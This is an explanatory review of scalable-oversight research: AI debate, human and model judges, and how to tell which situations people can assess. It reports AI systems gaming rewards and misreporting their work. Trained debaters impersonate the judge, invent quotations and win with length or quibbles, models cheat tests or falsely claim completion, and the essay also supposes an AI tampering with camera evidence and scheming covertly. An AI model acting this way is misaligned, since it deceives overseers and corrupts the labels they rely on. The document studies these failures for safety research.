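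They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. If 70 per cent of solutions are right, a judge who accepts all of them has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of 41.

| Task | Debater (share solved alone) | Judge (share solved alone) | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 points |
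| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three pairings that improved, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones it rejected barely changed. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for training, because rewarding a wrong solution teaches the model to produce more like it.

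Every debater solved more problems than its judge, yet debate failed in two of the five pairings, so a gap in general ability was not enough. In both failures, the critic was only about as good as the judge at assessing solutions, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict, it had done its own checking 82 per cent of the time after a consultancy but only 31 per cent after a debate. In the successful pairings, judges kept checking and scored within 3 points of the critic. Five pairings are too few to separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general capability.

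Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the whole debate 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The critic could also agree with the proposer, and both could win. The experiment therefore tested independent criticism more than the adversarial game the theorems describe.

A computer can check programs and puzzle answers, but developers most need oversight for work it can't check. A research note from November 2026 found that debate did little or no better than a single judge at reviewing research. Good test material is scarce even among checkable tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post about the same project, reports that the team abandoned several datasets because the labels were often wrong. On others, the models already scored about as high as the accuracy of the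 labels allowed.

### Debaters trained to win

Elasky's debaters had no training in debate. Training could teach models to find real flaws, but it could also teach them to fool the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) observed both effects in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to play two roles. As Alice, it solved a mathematics problem, and as Bob, it criticised the solution within a limit of 50 to 150 words. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged the solution eight times. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

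At its best, the model trained with debate solved 74.7 per cent of new problems. A model trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic peaked at 72.6 per cent, and one rewarded for correct answers reached 77.3 per cent. Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the other two.

The critic made a larger difference after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and did so about 90 per cent of the time when training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, so a developer without correct answers to check against would not have to guess when to stop training.

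Bob learned to exploit the judge too. He was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded only for verdicts against Alice, and late in training he rarely conceded. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably teach players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their word limit stopped Bob from winning with long criticisms, but such a limit can keep a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

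The team then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Letting Alice answer Bob's criticism helped this weaker judge, though it had made no difference with the normal one. Accuracy nearly matched that of the ordinary debate with the normal judge, but the arguments were poor. Bob invented quotations, and Alice replied in capital letters and made accusations.

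These benefits may depend on how well developers balance the game. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

### People with beliefs of their own

Human judges often have an opinion before the debate starts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptics. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with reference documents to cite.

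Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects that few people know about, such as the safety of "mirror life". They relied on the greater knowledge of the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, instead of giving it hidden documents. Each of their 507 participants took part in only one of five experiments. The table shows the share of correct judgements before and after the AI's arguments:

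| Judges | Debate | Assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| COVID-19 claims, sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Little-known technologies | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate mainly protected people with mainstream views from bad advice. Among these people, consultancy turned a correct judgement into a wrong one in 22.9 per cent of sessions, compared with 8.6 per cent for debate. For the sceptics, the difference could be due to chance.

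The last row is harder to interpret because the two groups started ten points apart. The debate group began below 50 per cent, so guessing at random would have improved their accuracy. The final scores differ by about nine points, which could also be due to chance because each experiment had roughly a hundred people. However, the debate group's improvement was statistically significant and raised their accuracy above 50 per cent.

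Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judges' verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones. The accuracy of these combined verdicts rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. Discussing the debate with other judges made no further difference.

### Deferring to the model

Both human studies compared debate with a consultant that had to defend the wrong answer about half the time. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a tougher, more realistic baseline. They knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with an oversight method than with open consultancy from a frontier model.

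The COVID-19 figures show how much this could matter. People sided with the consultant 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 63 per cent when it was wrong. If they had responded the same way to a consultant that was right three-quarters of the time, they would have judged about 72 per cent of claims correctly, slightly more than the 70 per cent they achieved with debate. They would have judged 75 per cent correctly by agreeing with that consultant every time.

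Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the conversations from Bowman's 2022 experiment, in which people and a model together had beaten either alone. On the exam questions, people who ended with the right answer sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with the wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. This suggests that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

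That strategy can score higher than either partner alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 per cent of four-option questions and guesses the rest, while the model gets 65 per cent right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. Alone, the person scores 47.5 per cent. Together they score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.65, or 75.5 per cent. If the model improves to 95 per cent, the person adds only 1.5 points. The person adds nothing if the model already knows everything they know.

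The evidence for this explanation is indirect, since harder questions may have led to longer conversations. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern, except on the questions about stories, where people had too little time to read the text and so could rarely have known the answer. Recchia and colleagues conclude only that the strategy "likely contributed" to the original success.

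They then ran two experiments using questions that few participants could answer unaided, on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. In the first, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, which had answered 75 per cent of them correctly when asked directly. People who only chatted with it answered 69 per cent correctly. People who first read AI-written arguments for both answers, a kind of one-turn debate, answered 73 per cent correctly, which was not a significant improvement.

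The arguments did make people less deferential. Someone who began at 50 per cent confidence in the model's answer would typically move to 74 per cent after reading both sides, compared with 83 per cent otherwise. People who read both sides were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This is similar to what Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found with model judges in 2024, although Recchia's team had not planned the comparison in advance.

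The second experiment tested research advice instead of debate. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They knew that the answers were usually but not always right. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could investigate to check its answer. The freelancers' final accuracy was 73 per cent with the list and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 was right 75 per cent of the time.

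Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Several said they had concluded that the AI was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. The advice was also mediocre. For the questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39 per cent of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The result suggests that judges may be misled if they know the model's answer before they start checking, but it does not show that a full debate would fail in the same way.

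### What a model judge can stand in for

Model judges make large trials affordable, but they behaved differently from human judges in a study by Carro and colleagues, which collected more than 75,000 verdicts from models and 507 from people. Claude Sonnet 4 began at 85 per cent accuracy on questions where people in the debate group began at 41 per cent, probably because its training data included the facts. It had less to gain from debate, and its accuracy fell to 79 per cent, narrowly missing statistical significance. GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while the small Gemma model fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

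The researchers also tried to imitate misinformed people by instructing models to hold a false general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then answered 13 per cent of questions correctly before the debate and 8 per cent afterwards. These results may reflect how well a model sticks to its instructions more than how people change their minds. In Rahman's study, models that imitated particular kinds of people instead did better than the human judges, reaching 78.5 per cent after a debate compared with the judges' 70.1 per cent.

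Experiments with model judges are most informative about training, because training requires far more verdicts than people could supply. Kenton's experiment showed that a critic can learn to win by length alone, which is a reason to check whether people have the same weakness. The experiment can't establish whether people would also resist the tricks that failed on Gemini. But if developers use last year's model to supervise this year's, experiments with model judges test nearly the same arrangement.

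With either kind of judge, most trials score only the verdict. When Bob won with a quibble about wording and Alice's answer happened to be wrong, the verdict counted as correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) object in *FindTheFlaws* that a judge may reject a wrong solution without finding what is wrong with it. They assembled solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, many with the errors marked by experts, so that researchers can check whether a critic has found a real error.

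## How can anyone tell which situations a human judge can assess?

A judge who rejects a wrong solution without finding the error may accept the next wrong one. Developers therefore need to recognise assessable situations, where they can rely on the judge's verdict to be correct. Easy-to-hard training takes its easy tasks from these situations. Developers who weight or filter labels need to know which labels to trust, and in amplification and debate someone has to decide which leaf questions people can answer. Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among the things debate needs to reward the right behaviour. Irving assumes that judges err on at most a small fraction of questions, without specifying which ones, but developers still have to choose the questions over which to measure that fraction.

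Whether a human judge can assess an answer depends on what produced it and what evidence the judge has, as well as on its subject. An engineer who reliably finds the faults in a student's program may miss those in a program written by a model that was rewarded in training for passing the engineer's checks. Someone watching the SmartVault through a rigged camera cannot tell whether the diamond is there, though anyone standing in the vault could. A list of topics that humans can judge would therefore go out of date whenever the model or the evidence changed.

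Imperfect sorting can also leave the worst errors in place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge gives 10,000 verdicts. A screening test removes 90 per cent of the errors caused by difficulty and 5 per cent of the correct verdicts, but none of the errors caused by tampering:

| Verdicts | Before screening | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 9,500 | 9,025 |
| Wrong because the case was difficult | 400 | 40 |
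| Wrong because of tampering | 100 | 100 |
| Error rate | 5% | 1.5% |
| Share of errors due to tampering | 20% | 71% |

The labels contain far fewer errors, but most of those that remain follow a pattern that a judge simulator could learn. Tampering makes about one label in 90 wrong, whereas Christiano and colleagues estimated that training might require an error rate well below one in 10,000.

### Confidence and agreement

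The easiest test is to ask judges how sure they are. *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that judges' stated confidence matched their accuracy more closely in the human debates that Michael's team ran than in consultancy. Debate might therefore make judges' confidence a more useful guide to what they can assess.

But calibration measures accuracy on average. A judge who is right on 99 per cent of the verdicts they give with 99 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated on those verdicts, yet the remaining 1 per cent could include every case of tampering. This could happen because people who watch the SmartVault's rigged footage have no reason to feel unsure.

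Agreement between judges is harder to inflate through overconfidence. If two judges make independent errors on a two-way choice and each is right with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Under these assumptions, judges who agree 53 per cent of the time would each be right 62 per cent of the time, and judges who agree 77 per cent of the time would each be right 87 per cent.

If the judges share a misconception, the calculation fails. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed that the aether existed, and they would have had good reason to think themselves qualified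 to judge.

### Research proposals as a test

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) reports data on confidence and agreement in a field with no answer key. The study tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5.

Four researchers read the proposals for each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion. For proposals that answered the same question, the rates of agreement were:

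| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and strong confidence before discussion was barely more informative than weak confidence. Only strong confidence followed by discussion clearly beat chance, in a group of 65 comparisons. Baig and colleagues tested this rule on the same judgements, from ten people, that they used to build the benchmark, so it may work less well elsewhere.

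The final benchmark includes only pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. No proposal appears in more than ten pairs, because without that limit one would have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs, covering 50 of the 135 proposals. Other researchers' scores matched the chosen answers an estimated 77 per cent of the time.

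The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 per cent of the answers. The others scored at least about 41 per cent, and none did clearly better than guessing, since random choices on 92 pairs would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 per cent when it had more time to reason.

Some of the failure occurred because the models often judged a proposal by how well it answered its original question, although they and the researchers had the same instructions not to focus on that. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall score, the model was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals came from the same question, which is far worse than guessing. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

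In the comments on the post announcing *TASTE*, a reader objected that the human figure came from people who had discussed the proposals, while the models had worked alone. A team member agreed that it would be more precise to say that the models did worse than pairs of researchers who had talked to each other. Another commenter calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion.

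These labels record which proposals some experienced researchers prefer when they feel sure. Nobody carried out the research, so the labels can't show which proposals would have succeeded. A model with a perfect score would be excellent at simulating the researchers' judgements, and a model that identified a flaw they had missed would lose points for it. If the researchers' errors were independent and equally frequent, a model that always identified the better proposal would match about 87 per cent of the labels. If the researchers shared a mistaken view of which techniques work, that model would match fewer.

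Experts' labels also depend on what the experts see. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares research-proposal labels derived from verdicts at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with labels from experts who read only the proposal. It separately examines the proposals on which the two sets of labels agree. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters recognised every proposal the experts called sound but only 5.4 per cent of those they called unsound. With a harsher prompt, it recognised 74.4 per cent of the sound proposals and 55.6 per cent of the unsound ones. A developer using the model to screen proposals would need trustworthy labels to decide how harsh to make the prompt.

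### Time, outcomes and forecasts

A verdict that survives further thought may seem safer to trust. Using recorded discussions from the proposal study, Baig and colleagues attribute 17 per cent of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 6 per cent to confusing text and 9 per cent to one person not knowing about earlier work. With extra time, people could resolve most of these by rereading carefully and searching the literature.

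Another 23 per cent came from different expectations about facts that only an experiment could settle, such as how well a technique would carry over to new models. Another 21 per cent came from different views of what makes research valuable, which may have no factual answer. So a stable verdict can mean that the judge has found the truth or, as with the SmartVault's rigged footage, that the available evidence contains nothing more that would change the verdict.

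Later outcomes provide new evidence. If the owner sells the diamond a year later, a jeweller will find out whether it is real, and the developers can then check every earlier verdict. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* credits this kind of correction for much of the progress in physics, where experiments expose bad ideas. It notes that correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

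Checking judgements against outcomes works badly when a mistake would be disastrous. Developers cannot safely release an AI to find out whether they were right to judge it safe. Outcomes also reveal only the mistakes that someone eventually detects. If a thief leaves a fake good enough to fool the jeweller, the developers will wrongly record the verdict as correct and may add it to their collection of trusted examples.

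A model could predict where human judges will make mistakes. Developers would have experts recheck a sample of verdicts, train the model to predict which the experts overturned, and send judges only the questions with a low predicted risk of error. This could catch errors caused by tiredness, misleading wording or subjects outside a judge's expertise.

The forecast will tend to miss the same mistakes as the people who rechecked the verdicts. Suppose judges make 100 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, and experts find the 60 caused by haste but none of the 40 caused by a misconception they share with the judges. The developers will then train the model to treat those 40 verdicts as correct. As the model gets better at forecasting the experts' corrections, it would become more confident in those 40 verdicts, and even with perfect forecasts it could place all of them in the safest group.

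### Why sorting situations leads to a regress

Each of these tests replaces one judgement with another. Somebody has to decide whether the judge's confidence is justified, whether the experts are independent, or whether the jeweller's inspection is reliable. That decision may be easier than the original one, but it still has to be justified, and the reasons given for it have to be justified too.

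Developers can't rely on the AI to tell them which situations a person can assess unless they have already solved the original problem of getting it to report honestly. Suppose the SmartVault's camera is rigged to show an ordinary room, and the developers ask the AI, "Can a person assess this footage?" An honest reporter would answer no. A judge simulator would answer yes, because a person who saw an ordinary room would think the footage was easy to assess.

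Sorting is hardest when a tampered situation and an ordinary one give the judge exactly the same evidence. A rule that uses only that evidence must treat them alike, however sophisticated its analysis. Accepting both lets tampered cases into the training data, while rejecting both discards every ordinary case that looks like a tampered one, which may be nearly all the ordinary cases.

Developers need information beyond the judge's evidence, such as the history of a case. They might film the vault before connecting the AI to its controls, when the AI could not have tampered with anything. They could also stage thefts in which an actor takes the diamond and the staff know where it went. They can trust these cases because they know how each one arose, whatever the footage looks like.

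Such a set will be narrow. It contains no tampering by an AI cleverer than the staff, which is the case that worries the owner. Developers could widen the set by adding cases that resemble the trusted ones, but a successful forgery also resembles them by design. The AI's internal activity might reveal a forgery by differing from anything recorded in the trusted cases. But unfamiliar activity can also have innocent causes, such as a new lamp in the vault. Developers who rejected all unfamiliar activity would keep the set narrow, and those who made exceptions would have to judge which causes were innocent.

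With random inspection, developers don't have to pick out suspicious cases. They could choose days by lottery, send an inspector into the vault and compare what the inspector finds with the judge's verdict. If 3,000 inspections found no mistakes, the developers could be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate was below one in 1,000. They would need about 30,000 inspections without a mistake to be equally confident that it was below one in 10,000.

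This gives an estimate for the whole set but doesn't identify the bad cases. It also depends on the inspector being able to see what the judge cannot, and on the AI being unable to predict which days will be inspected. If the AI tampers only on days without an inspection, the inspections will find no tampering.

### When the task is safety research

Companies hope to use AI to help make later AI systems safe, which would require people to judge a lot of research. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* explains why this may go wrong even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to sabotage it.

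A "crisp" task has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem. A "fuzzy" task lacks them, but people may still judge it well. For example, almost everyone can recognise a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone can define what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. A lack of clear criteria is therefore a warning sign, but it does not prove that people cannot judge a task reliably.

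Two tasks of the dangerous kind are hard to avoid. First, researchers cannot directly observe how an AI would behave with real power, so they measure substitutes, such as its honesty in a test, and have to decide how much the results mean. Second, they have to combine many results into one probability that the AI is not "scheming", or covertly pursuing a hidden goal.

The paper gives the example of ten studies that all suggest a new model is safe but share a mistaken assumption about how such models work. To see how much this could matter, suppose that scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and that each study gives a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time for a safe model and 30 per cent of the time for a scheming one. If the studies are independent, ten reassuring results leave a chance of scheming of about one in 59,000. But suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the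 shared assumption is false, and that in that case each study gives a reassuring result 90 per cent of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The chance of scheming is then about one in 11, and ten more reassuring results from studies that share the assumption would hardly change it.

A reviewer could check all ten studies one at a time, correctly approve each one, and still reach a badly overconfident conclusion. Choosing only a few key studies would make them simpler to combine, but somebody would have to judge which ones were key.

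Errors within a study may also be harder to find in AI research than in human research. Training that rewards approval favours mistakes that reviewers overlook. AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. In the paper's example, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. Copies of one model may repeat the same mistake across many papers, whereas separate human teams would have made different ones. The volume of work also leaves less time to check each piece. Eventually, the research may rely on concepts that no reviewer understands.

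These reasons are plausible, but most of them are predictions. The paper cites developers' reports that on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said 29 per cent of the time that it had finished. The figures show that current models misrepresent their work, but not how much of this reviewers miss, because researchers could count only the cases they recognised.

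Dividing the work into smaller questions helps if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole. But one of those questions might be how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a much larger one, and experts could disagree about that just as they do about the larger conclusion. The same problem affects training on easier substitute tasks. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests learns about honesty only if those tests measure it.

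In his August 2026 debate with Irving, Yudkowsky extended his doubts about current human institutions to "their close neighbors", according to the transcript that gustaf published. If he is right, modest reforms such as hiring more expert reviewers or giving them more time would not be enough. Irving disagreed strongly, but in the paper he co-wrote on automated alignment, he accepts that better-selected judges and better review procedures will probably be insufficient by themselves, and suggests that more sophisticated oversight protocols may be needed.

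Irving told the interviewer Tom Reed that he expects OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all to combine some training of the model's character with some version of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring. Monitoring still requires situations that a human can assess, because whoever reads an alert must decide whether the behaviour is harmful.

### Abstaining and passing questions on

If developers cannot sort every situation correctly, they can still let a model or a judge decline the doubtful ones. It can either abstain, which means giving no answer, or defer, which means passing the question to a slower or more capable procedure.

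Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, study an arrangement that uses both. A "solver" answers a question or abstains. An "auditor" then decides whether to accept the answer or flag it for a fuller investigation, such as a debate. In a small example, they assign the following values to the outcomes:

| Outcome | Value to the developers |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, accepted | 1.0 |
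| Wrong answer, flagged | 0.5 |
| Abstention | 0.1 |
| Correct answer, flagged | −0.3 |
| Wrong answer, accepted | −1.0 |

Suppose the solver has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and the auditor never flags a correct answer but catches a share c of wrong ones. An attempt is then worth 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.5c − (1 − c)), or 1.05c − 0.4. This exceeds the value of abstaining only if c is above about 0.48, so the solver should abstain unless the auditor catches about half of such mistakes. To set the rule correctly, developers have to know how well the auditor can assess the answer, which they didn't know at the start.

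Training an auditor also creates a problem familiar from tax inspection. Checking costs something, so it stops being worthwhile once nearly everyone is honest. Let the auditor earn R for catching a bad answer, lose F for flagging a good one, and pay C for each check. The auditor gains by checking only while the share of good answers is below:

(R − C) / (R + F)

With R = 1, F = 0.5 and C = 0.1, that share is 60 per cent. Above it, the auditor does better by never checking, so the solver can give bad answers without being caught. Harsher penalties for the solver do not change this threshold and only reduce how often the auditor has to check to deter bad answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use another algorithm to adjust the rewards throughout training, to stop either side from settling into a bad strategy.

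The researchers tested this on programming problems with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reduced what they call hallucinations by 52 per cent compared with the best alternatives. On a separate programming test, it reduced them by 32 per cent compared with a fixed reward. When the researchers trained only the solver, it learned to abstain from answering almost everything. A model can avoid mistakes by never answering, so developers have to reward useful answers as well as caution.

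Programs are an easier case because running them shows whether they work. In general, deferral helps only if something prompts the judge to defer and the next procedure can do better. For example, a judge may pass a confusing contract to a lawyer, but has no reason to pass on fake footage that looks real.

The SmartVault's owner could adopt a stricter policy and reject any plan whose effects people cannot follow, however good the forecast looks. This would exclude many ingenious attacks along with many ingenious defences. The owner loses little if ordinary plans are good enough to keep thieves out, but a lot if a rival or an attacker uses an AI without the same restriction.

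### Studying how judges fail

Research on human judgement can at least show which kinds of mistake are common. It needs tasks on which the researchers know more than the judges do, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recommends two sources of such tasks. The first is work that specialists can assess and other people cannot. Sandwiching experiments are based on this kind of work. The second is research completed after an AI model's training data ended. The researchers studying judgement know how the project turned out, while the model and any human helpers new to the subject have to rely on judgement.

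The second source allows a stronger test than predicting expert preferences. Developers could take the notes and code from the middle of a finished project, ask a judge which experiment to run next or what its result will mean, and compare the reply with what happened. The comparison would still favour projects that reached a clear result. Projects that ended in confusion would provide no usable answer, and those that ended in a false conclusion nobody has yet corrected would provide a wrong one.

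Better procedures for collecting judgements may also help. The paper mentions the Delphi method, in which experts give opinions over several rounds and revise them after seeing one another's. Baig and colleagues recommend asking researchers only about their own narrow specialities, recording how confident they are, and letting them discuss disagreements before giving a final judgement. These steps would have removed many misreadings in their study, but would also have made the judges' opinions more alike. Developers should therefore keep some judges out of each discussion, as the team did, to have independent opinions for comparison.

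*Automated alignment is harder than you think* also proposes an exercise in which one team tells AI agents to hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team of reviewers, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Because the first team knows where the errors are, it could count how many the reviewers miss and look for what those errors have in common. If the reviewers caught 95 per cent of wrong calculations but only 20 per cent of tests that measured the wrong thing, developers could stop treating the reviewers' approval of a test's design as a reliable label. The results would cover only the kinds of error that the first team and its agents had managed to produce on purpose.
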